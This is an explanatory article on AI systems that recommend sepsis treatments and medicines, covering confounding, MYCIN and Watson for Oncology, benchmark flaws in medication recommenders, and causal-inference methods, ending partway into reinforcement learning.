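# AI systems that recommend diagnoses, treatments and medicines, and how clinicians can judge their advice

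## What are AI treatment recommenders, and what must clinicians be assured of?

An AI treatment recommender is a computer system that reads a patient's medical record and proposes a diagnosis, a treatment, a dose or a set of medicines. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1970s, first from hand-written rules, later from models that learn from hospital records, and most recently from language models, which produce text and can read a doctor's notes. With all of these methods, a clinician (a doctor, nurse or pharmacist) still has to judge the advice and decide whether to act on it, often within minutes and often without seeing how the system reached it.

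*Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care with septic shock caused by severe pneumonia. He is on a ventilator, and even on pure oxygen his blood oxygen saturation is only 88%. His kidneys are failing. He has already had the usual starting dose of intravenous fluid and is receiving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.35 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but his blood pressure is still only 95/60. If an AI system then recommended another 500 ml of fluid over the next four hours and a slightly lower dose of norepinephrine, should the doctor agree?

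### Sepsis and the dispute over its treatment

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by a disordered immune response to infection. *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) reports an estimated 48,000 deaths from it a year in the United Kingdom. The immune response makes blood vessels relax and leak, so blood pressure falls, less blood returns to the heart, and the organs run short of oxygen. Patients are in septic shock if, despite adequate fluid, they need drugs to keep their mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) at 65 mmHg or above, and their blood lactate, which rises when the circulation is failing, exceeds 2 mmol per litre. About 40% of patients in septic shock die.

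Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution called a crystalloid, fills the veins, so more blood returns to the heart and the heart pumps more with each beat. Vasopressors narrow the blood vessels, and norepinephrine is the standard first choice. But the benefit of a dose of fluid often fades within an hour, while the fluid leaks into the tissues, where it can fill the lungs and congest the kidneys. Araghi estimates that, at any given moment, extra fluid would not make the heart pump more blood in roughly half of unstable intensive care patients. Vasopressors can cut off blood supply to tissue, and patients on them usually need an intensive care bed.

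Experts disagree about how much fluid to start with. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. The *European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) 2025 clinical practice guideline* suggests up to 30 ml per kilogram. For a person of 70 kg, 2.1 litres is therefore the minimum under the first guideline and the maximum under the second. Prescott (2026), first author of the full text of the Surviving Sepsis guideline, defends the minimum by arguing that harm from fluid generally starts above about 50 ml per kilogram, but concedes that no prospective study has compared different starting volumes. The man in Araghi's case has already had 30 ml per kilogram. Beyond that amount, the Surviving Sepsis guideline gives no number and accepts either a generous or a sparing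 approach, depending on the patient.

Three months after that guideline, *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial of the question that randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients whose blood pressure had stayed low after at least a litre of fluid. In the first group, staff stopped the fluid and started a vasopressor at once, giving further fluid only in 250 ml doses. In the second, they gave as much as another litre within the hour, then 500 ml doses as needed, and started vasopressors later. After 24 hours the typical patient had received 1,140 ml in the first group and 2,248 ml in the second. At 90 days, the median number of days alive and out of hospital was 76 in both. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the first group and 5.0% of the second.

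Clinicians who commented on the trial by Peake and colleagues for a McMaster University service disagreed about what it showed. An infectious disease specialist thought the debate could now end. An intensive care specialist thought the trial was too small to detect an important difference in deaths, and that its figures tended to favour fluid. Peter Jones, who led the trial in New Zealand, says in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that clinicians can use either approach, depending on the patient. The doctor still has to work out which approach each patient needs. As Araghi points out, the trial compared two fixed strategies and did not test adjusting the dose to each patient's physiology. For the man with pneumonia, Araghi leans towards more vasopressor rather than more fluid, which his lungs and kidneys may not tolerate. The screen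 in the example proposes the reverse, and no trial shows which is right.

### What makes a system a recommender

Builders of sepsis recommenders try to fit the dose to the patient. The best-known system, the AI Clinician, learned from the records of past patients what doses of fluid and vasopressor to recommend.

Hospitals already use other software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice, called clinical decision support. Much of it doesn't recommend anything. An alert goes off when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as lactate rising above 2, and leaves the response to the staff. A risk score turns a patient's measurements into a number. APACHE II, which Peake and colleagues used to describe their patients, runs from 0 to 71, and a higher score means a greater risk of death. A reference tool, such as a searchable guideline, contains the same text for every patient.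 A recommender goes further than these tools by recommending a specific action for one patient, such as giving this man 500 ml.

The line between recommenders and other clinical tools is not always clear. A drug-allergy alert that also suggests a substitute drug is already a small recommender. A language model that summarises research is a reference tool, but it becomes a recommender when a doctor pastes in a patient's notes and asks what to do.

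### Why a good prediction can be bad advice

A system can predict deaths accurately without being able to identify treatments that would prevent them. A predictor estimates how often similar patients died when they happened to receive two litres of fluid. A recommender must estimate how likely this patient is to die if someone gives him two litres, and how likely if someone gives him one. In the notation of causal inference, the first quantity is P(death | fluid, patient) and the second is P(death | do(fluid), patient), where "do" marks a dose that someone sets rather than one that is only observed.

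A model can predict deaths well and still be a poor guide to treatment. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 40% of 100 severely ill patients and 10% of 100 mildly ill patients will die, whether or not they get extra fluid. Doctors give extra fluid to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Among the 100 who get it, 34 die (32 severe, 2 mild). Among the 100 who do not, 16 die (8 severe, 8 mild). A model that treats extra fluid as a sign of danger will predict deaths well, but a recommender that withheld fluid for that reason would save no one.

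This distortion is called confounding. Comparing severe patients only with other severe patients removes it in this example only because severity is the single difference between patients and is recorded in the data. In practice, doctors also act on things they see at the bedside and never write down, so the data may leave out differences that affected their choice of treatment.

Real sepsis records have the same problem. McMullan and Silversides cite an analysis in which patients who accumulated more fluid died more often, even after correction for how ill they were, but they warn that the fluid may have been only a marker of worse illness. Prescott, by contrast, cites a study of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received about 4 litres died less often than those who received about 1.6 or about 6. A system trained on such data could learn to recommend less fluid or more, depending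 on which records it used and what it corrected for.

Random assignment breaks the link between how ill patients are and what treatment they receive. The FEAST trial, which McMullan and Silversides also describe, randomly assigned more than 3,000 severely ill children with fever to receive a rapid dose of fluid or not. About 10.5% of those who got it died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. This difference is evidence about the effect of fluid, but the trial took place in African hospitals with little access to ventilators, and its results do not transfer directly to an adult intensive care unit.

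### Records, training data and opacity

Most recommenders nevertheless learn from electronic health records, because these are plentiful. An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, test results, medicines and notes. Privacy rules keep most of these files closed to outsiders, so many research groups use MIMIC, a public database of de-identified hospital and intensive care records from Boston.

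A model learns from records called its training data. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be thousands or billions, until the model's outputs fit the data. The model can therefore take on the prescribing habits of the doctors who made the records, and it may do worse on kinds of patients those doctors seldom saw. Even with more records, the data would not show how a patient would have responded to a different dose, because each patient's file records only what happened after the dose they got.

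Users, and often the builders too, cannot follow how the system got from its input to its output, because its internal numbers cannot be read as reasons. This is called opacity, and medical AI has not always had it.

### From MYCIN to language models

MYCIN, a program begun at Stanford in 1972, chose antibiotics using if-then rules about infectious diseases. A doctor who doubted its advice could ask it to justify the choice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had received, then asked eight outside experts to rate every prescription without knowing its source. The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30%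 for the student.

The study was carefully designed for its time, and few later systems have been rated by judges who did not know that a computer was among the candidates. But the result is weaker than it looks. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The experts rated even MYCIN's advice unacceptable about a third of the time, largely because they disagreed with one another about the right drugs. A physician had also done a good part of the work already by condensing each case into a summary. Yu and colleagues left open whether MYCIN would help patients, whether doctors would accept it, and how the law would treat it.

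Four decades later, IBM was selling Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, to hospitals around the world. IBM had trained the system with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to internal IBM slides described in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), that training was mostly to blame for the unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Doctors had invented the patients used in training, with between 106 cases (ovarian cancer) and 635 (lung cancer) for each type of cancer, and only one or two doctors per type had taught the system which treatments to recommend. IBM executives had told customers that the advice drew on data from real patients. In one example, Watson recommended bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries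 a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage.

Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this case came from a system test and that no real patient was involved. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and said its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The article also states that no patients were harmed. STAT reported only that the slides did not mention any harm, which is probably a safer claim because a slide deck is an unlikely place to record it. The slides also bluntly criticized IBM's own studies, which had measured how often Watson agreed with oncologists, a design that made bad results unlikely. A system can agree with doctors most of the time and still give dangerous advice in the remaining cases, and agreement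 alone cannot show that patients do any better.

Systems that learn from large numbers of real records avoid Watson's reliance on invented patients, but they are subject to the confounding described above, and most lack readable rules like MYCIN's. A single language model can now handle a wider range of tasks, including summarising a chart, suggesting a diagnosis and writing a care plan, but the fluent reasons it gives may not match how it reached its answer.

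Physicians' use of AI is growing fast, though mostly for less risky tasks. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of American physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who are only aware of such tools. The most common use was summarizing research, at 39%. Only 17% reported using AI to help with diagnosis, the closest use to a recommender on the published list.

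### Four kinds of assurance

About 88% of the same physicians said validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body was important for them to adopt more of these tools, and they ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory measures that would lead them to do so. Engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They may set out the argument in a document called a safety case. A clinician at the bedside needs assurance of four things, each of which is tested in the later sections.

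On average, patients whose clinicians use the system must do better, or at least no worse, than patients whose clinicians do not. Neither MYCIN's ratings nor Watson's agreement studies measured whether they do.

The system also has to work for the individual patient being treated. The man with pneumonia is obese, has an irregular heartbeat and is losing kidney function. A system could perform well overall across thousands of patients but still give bad advice for the few who resemble him.

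Clinicians must be able to notice when the system is wrong. An oncologist has a fair chance of catching a recommendation to give bevacizumab to a bleeding patient, because the warning is on the drug's label. Advice to give half a litre too much fluid is much harder to catch, because specialists disagree about the right amount and the damage may not appear for a day or two.

Finally, someone must be responsible for the outcome. When STAT asked about Watson, Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that treatment decisions ultimately require the treating physician's judgement. On that view, the responsibility falls on a doctor who did not build the system or choose its training data, and who may be unable to check its reasoning.

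## How does a system choose medicines from a patient's record?

Builders train a medicine recommender to predict which medicines doctors prescribed during a hospital visit, given that visit's diagnoses and procedures and the record of all earlier visits. The list it proposes for a patient's current visit is therefore an estimate of what other doctors would have prescribed, though a doctor who sees it may take it for a judgement about what would help the patient.

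A hypothetical woman with an irregular heartbeat, high cholesterol and a painful knee is in hospital for the second time. Her doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent clots, metoprolol to slow her heart, atorvastatin for the cholesterol and paracetamol for the knee. The recommender has to reconstruct this prescription from the rest of her record.

### From codes to a list

Hospitals store diagnoses and procedures as standard codes. The program gives each possible code a fixed position in a long row of digits, and writes 1 where the patient has that code and 0 everywhere else. *SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used 1,958 diagnosis codes, 1,430 procedure codes and 131 medicines from MIMIC. Each "medicine" is a class of drugs from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, an international classification. Warfarin and heparin, for example, are in the same class. The classes don't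 include doses.

Next the program condenses the visits. It replaces every code with a short list of numbers, which it learns during training, and adds these lists up into a summary of the visit, e(t). A recurrent neural network then reads the visits in order, and at each one combines the new summary with what it has kept from the earlier ones:

h(t) = RNN(e(t), h(t−1))

The last h(t) represents the whole patient. Yang and colleagues explain that the history matters because someone newly diagnosed with high blood pressure should not get the same medicine as someone who has had it for more than two years.

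The system gives every medicine a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest design, it multiplies the patient's numbers by a set of learned weights for that medicine, adds up the products and converts the total to a number in that range. It then recommends each medicine whose score is above a threshold, often 0.5. For the woman with the painful knee, the scores might be 0.9 for warfarin, 0.8 for metoprolol, 0.7 for atorvastatin, 0.6 for ibuprofen and 0.4 for paracetamol. The system would then recommend ibuprofen in place of paracetamol, which is a bad swap because ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed and warfarin makes bleeding harder to stop.

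### Penalising dangerous pairs

To discourage such pairs, builders use a drug interaction graph, a network that links two medicines if a database lists a harmful interaction between them. Many take these links from TWOSIDES, a database that researchers built by mining reports of side effects in people taking two drugs at once.

Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The details vary, but the usual form is:

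loss = prediction error + λ × interaction penalty

prediction error = −Σ [y(i) log p(i) + (1 − y(i)) log(1 − p(i))], summed over all medicines i

interaction penalty = Σ D(i,j) p(i) p(j), summed over all pairs of medicines i and j

Here p(i) is the score for medicine i, and y(i) is 1 if the doctors prescribed it and 0 otherwise. D(i,j) is 1 if the graph joins medicines i and j and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

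In the example, ibuprofen's score of 0.6 adds 0.92 to the prediction error, because the doctors did not prescribe it, and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the penalty. If training lowered the score to 0.2, both amounts would fall, to 0.22 and 0.18. The two terms conflict when doctors prescribed both medicines in a listed pair, which they often do. In the data that Yang and colleagues used, about 8% of the pairs in doctors' own prescriptions were on the interaction list. A system that copies doctors accurately will copy those pairs too. Shang, Xiao and colleagues (2018) noticed in *GAMENet* that accuracy and interactions often rose together during training.

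### The Jaccard score and the interaction rate

Researchers usually report a Jaccard score and an interaction rate. The Jaccard score measures how closely the proposed list matches the doctors' list. It is the number of medicines on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. The interaction rate is the share of all medicine pairs in the proposed list that are linked in the interaction graph.

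The doctors chose warfarin, metoprolol, atorvastatin and paracetamol, and the system proposed warfarin, metoprolol, atorvastatin and ibuprofen. Three medicines are on both lists and five are on at least one, so the Jaccard score is 3/5. The four proposed medicines make six pairs. If a toy interaction graph contains only the pair warfarin and ibuprofen, one of the six pairs interacts and the interaction rate is 1/6.

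Now suppose the system drops ibuprofen and proposes nothing for pain, leaving the woman's knee untreated. Both scores improve. Three medicines are still on both lists, but only four are now on either, so Jaccard rises to 3/4, and the interaction rate falls to 0.

### GAMENet and SafeDrug

Shang and colleagues built GAMENet partly because earlier systems that used a patient's history had ignored drug interactions. GAMENet combines the patient's summary with two stores. The first holds a graph of the medicines that doctors have prescribed together, and the program subtracts a weighted version of the interaction graph from it. The second holds the patient's earlier visits, and the program gives more weight to what doctors prescribed at the visits most like today's.

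On MIMIC, GAMENet reached a Jaccard score of 0.451 and a drug interaction rate of 0.0749, slightly below the 0.0777 in the doctors' own prescriptions. Shang and colleagues also tested a rule that repeats the previous visit's medicines, which had a Jaccard score of 0.391. GAMENet, with about 450,000 adjustable numbers, scored 0.06 higher than this rule, which anyone could apply by hand.

SafeDrug, built by Yang and colleagues, also uses the chemical structure of the drugs. One part of the system represents each molecule as atoms joined by bonds, updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours, and averages the results into a fingerprint for the drug. Another part breaks the molecules into 491 fragments, estimates which fragments the patient's condition calls for, and favours medicines that contain them. SafeDrug scored 0.521 with an interaction rate of 0.0589. A version with only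 the fragments scored 0.517, so the fingerprints contributed little. The program has to average the fingerprints of all the drugs in an ATC class, however different their molecules, which may blur the fingerprints.

Yang and colleagues also trained separate models with different ceilings on the interaction rate. With a ceiling of 0.08, the model proposed about 21 medicines per visit and scored 0.525. With a ceiling of zero, it proposed about 14 and scored 0.420, and its interaction rate fell to 0.0073. They suggest that doctors could use the ceiling to balance accuracy against interactions, but a doctor could not tell from the scores which of the seven missing medicines the patient needed.

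### Designs of 2026

Newer systems keep the same outline but change what goes into the scores. *HADRec* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) replaces the recurrent network with a language model, LLaMA-7B. A template turns the record into a paragraph of English covering up to three earlier visits and the current diagnoses and procedures. The system then works down the ATC hierarchy, for instance from cardiovascular drugs to a particular class of them, and an extra term in the loss discourages choices that do not fit the level above. HADRec scored 0.552 on MIMIC-III, the version of the database that GAMENet and SafeDrug used, but the language model alone, without the chemistry or the hierarchy, already reached 0.540. HADRec's interaction rate of 0.0774 is also well above SafeDrug's, so the paper's claim of a high safety standard is hard to accept.

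*Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) describes EviDrug, which also looks up similar cases among other patients. A similar patient may have received one drug that suits the new patient and another that does not, so EviDrug weighs the cases separately for each medicine. It then corrects each medicine's score using, among other things, how often doctors prescribed that medicine alongside each diagnosis. After each pass through the training data, the program measures the rate of drug interactions in the lists it recommends, then raises the weight λ if the rate is above a target and lowers it if the rate is below.

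On MIMIC-IV, a larger and newer version of the database, EviDrug scored 0.499 with an interaction rate of 0.0522. It had the highest Jaccard score of 13 systems there and on two other intensive care databases. Training with the adjustable λ cut the interaction rate by 6% to 9% compared with the same training without the penalty, and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Hospitals differ in which medicines they stock and which ones their doctors prefer. *HEM-Med* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate these local habits from general medical practice, using records from 149 American hospitals. A language model first links each past prescription to at most one diagnosis, procedure or abnormal test result that might explain it. HEM-Med stores a link as general experience if it is common enough and appears in at least four hospitals. It stores a hospital's habits as the difference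 between how often that hospital prescribes a medicine for a finding and the rate across all the hospitals. When it assembles the final list of medicines, it penalises severe drug interactions more than mild ones.

HEM-Med scored 0.325 and SafeDrug 0.294 on the same records. Both scores are far below those from MIMIC, which suggests that prescribing across many hospitals is harder to predict than prescribing in one, though the two databases also differ in other ways.

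| System | Source | Records | Jaccard | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMENet | Shang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 0.451 | 0.0749 |
| SafeDrug | Yang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 0.521 | 0.0589 |
| HADRec | Wang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 0.552 | 0.0774 |
| EviDrug | Li and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | 0.499 | 0.0522 |
| HEM-Med | Xiao and colleagues | 149 hospitals (eICU) | 0.325 | 0.0831 |

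The scores in these rows cannot be used to rank the systems, even where the database is the same. GAMENet scored 0.451 in its original paper but 0.507 when Yang and colleagues ran it, and it proposed 27 medicines per visit instead of 14. Simpler methods also do better than the headline results suggest. *CafeMed* (Ren, Ju and Lee, 2025) reports 0.543 for its own system on MIMIC-III, 0.499 for GAMENet and 0.492 for logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. Logistic regression and GAMENet tied on MIMIC-IV.

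### Past prescriptions as the right answer

All these scores treat the doctors' prescription as correct. Saxena and Shibata (2026), in *GraphDiffMed*, report a Jaccard score of 0.558 on MIMIC-III, higher than any in the table, but write that such scores measure how doctors prescribe and do not show which treatment is best. If doctors habitually overuse a drug, a system scores higher for overusing it too. The next section covers the harder problem of learning from patients' outcomes instead.

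Shang and colleagues demonstrate GAMENet with an example that shows the difficulty. A patient with a brain tumour came to hospital twice. At the first visit the diagnoses included high blood lipids, and the doctors prescribed a lipid-lowering drug. At the second the diagnoses included high cholesterol, but the doctors did not prescribe a lipid-lowering drug. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have been correcting an interaction with a painkiller. The doctors may equally have forgotten the drug, or delayed it past the first 24 hours, after which the data don't include prescriptions. Whatever the reason, a system that recommended a lipid-lowering drug at the second visit would score lower for it.

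*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) gives more direct evidence that records are a poor standard for judging a system's answers. The researchers were testing a language model that looks for problems in patients' existing prescriptions, and they first checked whether they could use coded records to identify its correct answers. Medicines changed within three months of 30.8% of medication reviews that had found a problem and 30.2% of those that had found none. The researchers therefore had an experienced clinician judge every case instead.

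Even good doctors often choose different medicines. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that patients whose clinical condition is 80% to 90% similar may share less than half of their medicines. A system therefore can't be expected to achieve a perfect Jaccard score, and a score of 0.55 is hard to interpret. A better benchmark than a perfect score would be the overlap between lists that two doctors wrote independently for the same patient.

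Easy cases also raise the scores a lot. Li and colleagues scored medicine classes already in a patient's earlier records separately from new ones. They used the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct medicines divided by the combined length of the recommended and prescribed lists. On MIMIC-IV, EviDrug scored 0.74 for classes the patient had received before and 0.46 for new ones. The lower score matters more, because a doctor rarely needs a computer to suggest continuing a patient's blood pressure tablets, and help is more useful in choosing something new.

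### Interactions without dose or severity

Most of these graphs record only whether two medicines interact, not how severe the interaction is. Shang and colleagues kept only the 40 most severe types of interaction in TWOSIDES, but their graph does not rank those interactions by severity. Saxena and Shibata point out that intensive care doctors sometimes need to prescribe interacting medicines, and manage the risk by monitoring the patient or changing the dose or timing. The interaction rate gives these pairs the same weight as pairs that no patient should receive.

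Some listed pairs are also doubtful. The GAMENet graph links the class containing paracetamol to the class containing atorvastatin, and Shang and colleagues give myoma, a benign muscle tumour, as a possible harm. Few doctors would hesitate to prescribe paracetamol with a statin. If this graph replaced the toy one, the doctors' own prescription for the woman would have an interaction rate of at least 1/6.

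Missing information can make a medicine look safe. When the TWOSIDES database has no interaction data for a medicine, Wang and colleagues enter zeros, the same value they use for pairs of medicines with no known interaction. The resulting graph therefore gives a system trained on it no warning about a drug that few people have taken.

HEM-Med's severity scores are an improvement, but the formula weakens the penalty for drug pairs that doctors often prescribe together. This makes sense if doctors use those pairs knowingly and watch for trouble, but pairs prescribed out of habit also get the weaker penalty, even though they may be no safer.

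A low interaction rate can still mean many interactions, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of medicines. For MIMIC-IV patients who had at least 11 medicines at their previous visit, EviDrug proposed an average of 28 medicines. Its interaction rate for these patients was 5.3%, or about 29 pairs listed as interacting per patient. A pharmacist could not investigate all of them in the few minutes available for one prescription.

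The lack of doses matters most for the man with pneumonia and septic shock. A recommender of this kind could propose only intravenous fluid and the class of drugs that includes norepinephrine, which he is already receiving. His doctor needs to know how much of each to give, and the output can't include that.

### Missing patients and extra information

Because these systems learn from earlier visits, researchers usually exclude patients who came to hospital only once. Yang and colleagues were left with 14,995 of the roughly 50,000 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. This also excludes everyone who died during their first stay, so the data leave out many of the sickest patients. Among the remaining patients, Saxena and Shibata found that their system more often missed medicines that doctors prescribe rarely or only for short episodes. Such failures can go unnoticed when results are averaged over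 thousands of visits.

The tests may also give the systems information that a doctor would not have. Hospital coders assign the diagnosis codes in MIMIC for billing, after the stay is over. GAMENet uses these codes to predict the medicines prescribed in the first 24 hours, when the doctors may not yet have known what was wrong. It is unclear how much this inflates the scores, but the effect can be large in related work. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build clinical models, cites a case in which the accuracy of models predicting deaths in hospital rose from 0.242 to 0.444, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they could use information that would not have been available at the time.

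Differences in data preparation make the results even harder to check. Three papers start from the same 6,350 MIMIC-III patients, but the average number of medicines per visit is 8.80 in Shang and colleagues' paper, 11.44 in Yang and colleagues' and 19.57 in Wang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' interaction graph has 448 interacting pairs, while Saxena and Shibata's has 1,318, so the same list of medicines could have a different interaction rate in each paper. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review of research on the database, reports that other groups have had trouble reproducing published results exactly, even with the same data, partly because papers do not make clear which patients they included or how they cleaned the records.

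### Tests with clinicians and pharmacists

A brief search found no published critique specifically of the medicine-recommendation benchmarks, and no study in which doctors or pharmacists used one of these systems while treating patients. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) is typical. It calls its system, SEMPA, a research prototype and reports tests only on past records.

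Clinicians have sometimes judged these systems by reading the medication plans they produce. In *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of plans without knowing which system had produced each. They rated every plan on a five-point scale for qualities such as correctness, safety and completeness, and marked any that seemed unsafe. A review like this can catch the untreated knee, which does not show up in the Jaccard score or the interaction rate. The researchers caution that the review is not evidence that the system works in practice.

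The three clinicians in the HEM-Med study checked 300 of the links that the language model had drawn between medicines and findings, but they did not rate the recommendations. The agreement scores of 0.81 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect, measure how closely the clinicians agreed with one another, not how many of the links were right.

*PACE-RAG* (2026) describes a recommender built on a language model. The paper used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each medicine the system added at one stage had a clinical connection to the patient's condition, under deliberately inclusive criteria. Ibuprofen for a painful knee would probably pass that test even in a patient on warfarin, although taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding.

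## How does a system learn which treatment will help a particular patient?

A medicine recommender copies what doctors prescribed. To learn which treatment would have helped, a program also needs the patients' outcomes, and it has to compare what happened to each patient with what would have happened under a different treatment, which no one observed.

### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

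One decision for the man with pneumonia is whether to give him another 500 ml of fluid. Y(1) is his outcome if he gets it, and Y(0) is his outcome if he does not. Each equals 1 if he dies within 90 days and 0 if he survives. Statisticians call these his potential outcomes. The effect of the fluid on him is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the fluid would save him, +1 if it would kill him and 0 if it would make no difference.

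Nobody can observe that difference. If the doctor gives the fluid, the record will show Y(1) but not Y(0). Withholding fluid the next day would not reveal Y(0) either, because his condition will have changed by then. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary prediction avoids this problem. A hospital can check a program's predictions of death against recorded deaths, but it has no record of treatment effects.

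Researchers therefore estimate an average over similar patients, the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E means the average, X is the patient characteristics in the record, and x is this patient's values. If τ(x) is −0.05, five fewer of every 100 such patients would die with the fluid than without it. Two men with identical records get the same τ(x), even if the fluid would save one and harm the other by filling his lungs, although papers often call such estimates individualised.

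Trials usually report the average effect across all patients, which can hide large differences between them. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* describes a re-analysis of two randomised trials, ProCESS and ARISE, which compared usual sepsis care with a protocol that adjusted treatment to reach target measurements. The researchers modelled each patient's response and divided the patients into fifths. In the fifth least likely to benefit, 31% died under the protocol and 23% under usual care. In the fifth most likely to benefit, the figures were 21% and 31%. The protocol may therefore harm some patients and save others, but a model picked out these groups after the trials had ended, so the pattern still needs testing on new patients.

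### How a helpful drug can look harmful

In the earlier example of confounding, extra fluid had no effect but looked dangerous. Confounding can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose doctors give a drug to most of their severely ill patients and few of their mildly ill ones:

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
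| 100 mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

A program that compared only the totals would estimate that the drug causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients. Within each row, though, patients do better with the drug, since τ(severe) is −0.10 and τ(mild) is −0.05. If all 200 patients took it, 40 severe and 5 mild patients would die, 45 in total. If none took it, 50 severe and 10 mild patients would die, 60 in total, so giving the drug to everyone would prevent 15 deaths.

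As in the earlier example, this correction works only if the hospital recorded severity. If it didn't, data from more patients of the same kind would make the answer more precise but still wrong.

### Three assumptions

With W = 1 for patients who got the treatment and W = 0 for those who did not, *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) gives the step from records to effects:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = E[Y | W = 1, X = x] − E[Y | W = 0, X = x]

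The left side of the equation is what the doctor wants to know, and the right side is a difference between two death rates that anyone with the records can estimate. The two sides are equal if three assumptions hold, but hospital records rarely guarantee that they do.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the recorded treatment. This assumption is doubtful when one label covers several treatments. For example, a record may show that a patient received 500 ml of fluid but not whether it went in over ten minutes or four hours, and the two rates could affect the patient differently. Feuerriegel and colleagues pair consistency with the assumption that treating one patient does not change another patient's outcome.

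Overlap means that some patients with the same x got the treatment and others did not. In the example, 20 severe patients did not get the drug. In a real intensive care unit, almost every patient with collapsing blood pressure gets a vasopressor, which leaves hardly any untreated patients for comparison.

Unconfoundedness means that, among patients with the same x, the choice of treatment had nothing to do with how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment makes this true. In ordinary care it fails if, for example, a doctor withholds fluid because an ultrasound shows poor heart function and the ultrasound is not in the data. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that the assumption is hard to check, and that an estimate can have the wrong sign if it fails. Adding variables to X makes unconfoundedness more plausible, but leaves fewer patients who match on all of them, so overlap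 gets worse.

Observational studies of early vasopressors in septic shock contradict one another. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review, attributes this mainly to confounding from differences in how ill the patients were, and to inconsistent definitions of "early" and of "complete" fluid treatment.

*The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) describes a recommender that relies on the same assumptions. Its builders used data from 8,039 emergency visits for sepsis at two hospitals. One model predicts the risk of death if the patient gets less than two litres of fluid in the first six hours, and another predicts it for two litres or more. The system recommends whichever amount has the lower predicted risk. The researchers estimate that following its advice would have cut deaths in hospital from 7.1% to 4.3%.

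That would be a remarkable gain from a choice between two amounts of fluid, and there are reasons to doubt it. The adjustment for confounding covers only what the hospitals recorded. Choosing the lower of two uncertain predictions also tends to select one that is too low, so some of the gain may be prediction error. The two models rank patients by risk of death fairly well, scoring 0.85 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a model can do this without correctly estimating the fluid's effect.

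### Learning from a series of doses

Septic patients need new treatment decisions every few hours, and each one affects the next. Fluid given at noon changes the blood pressure at four o'clock, which the doctor then uses to set the vasopressor dose. An analysis that treated the four o'clock pressure as a fixed trait of the patient would miss part of the fluid's effect.

Reinforcement learning is used for a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes its parts in medical terms. The state is the patient's condition at one time, and an action is a treatment. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, much like a prognosis. The reward is a number that scores the result of an action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest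 total reward over the course of treatment.

One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table of values Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the total future reward if the patient is in state s, gets action a now and gets the best available treatment from then on. The program starts with arbitrary values and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

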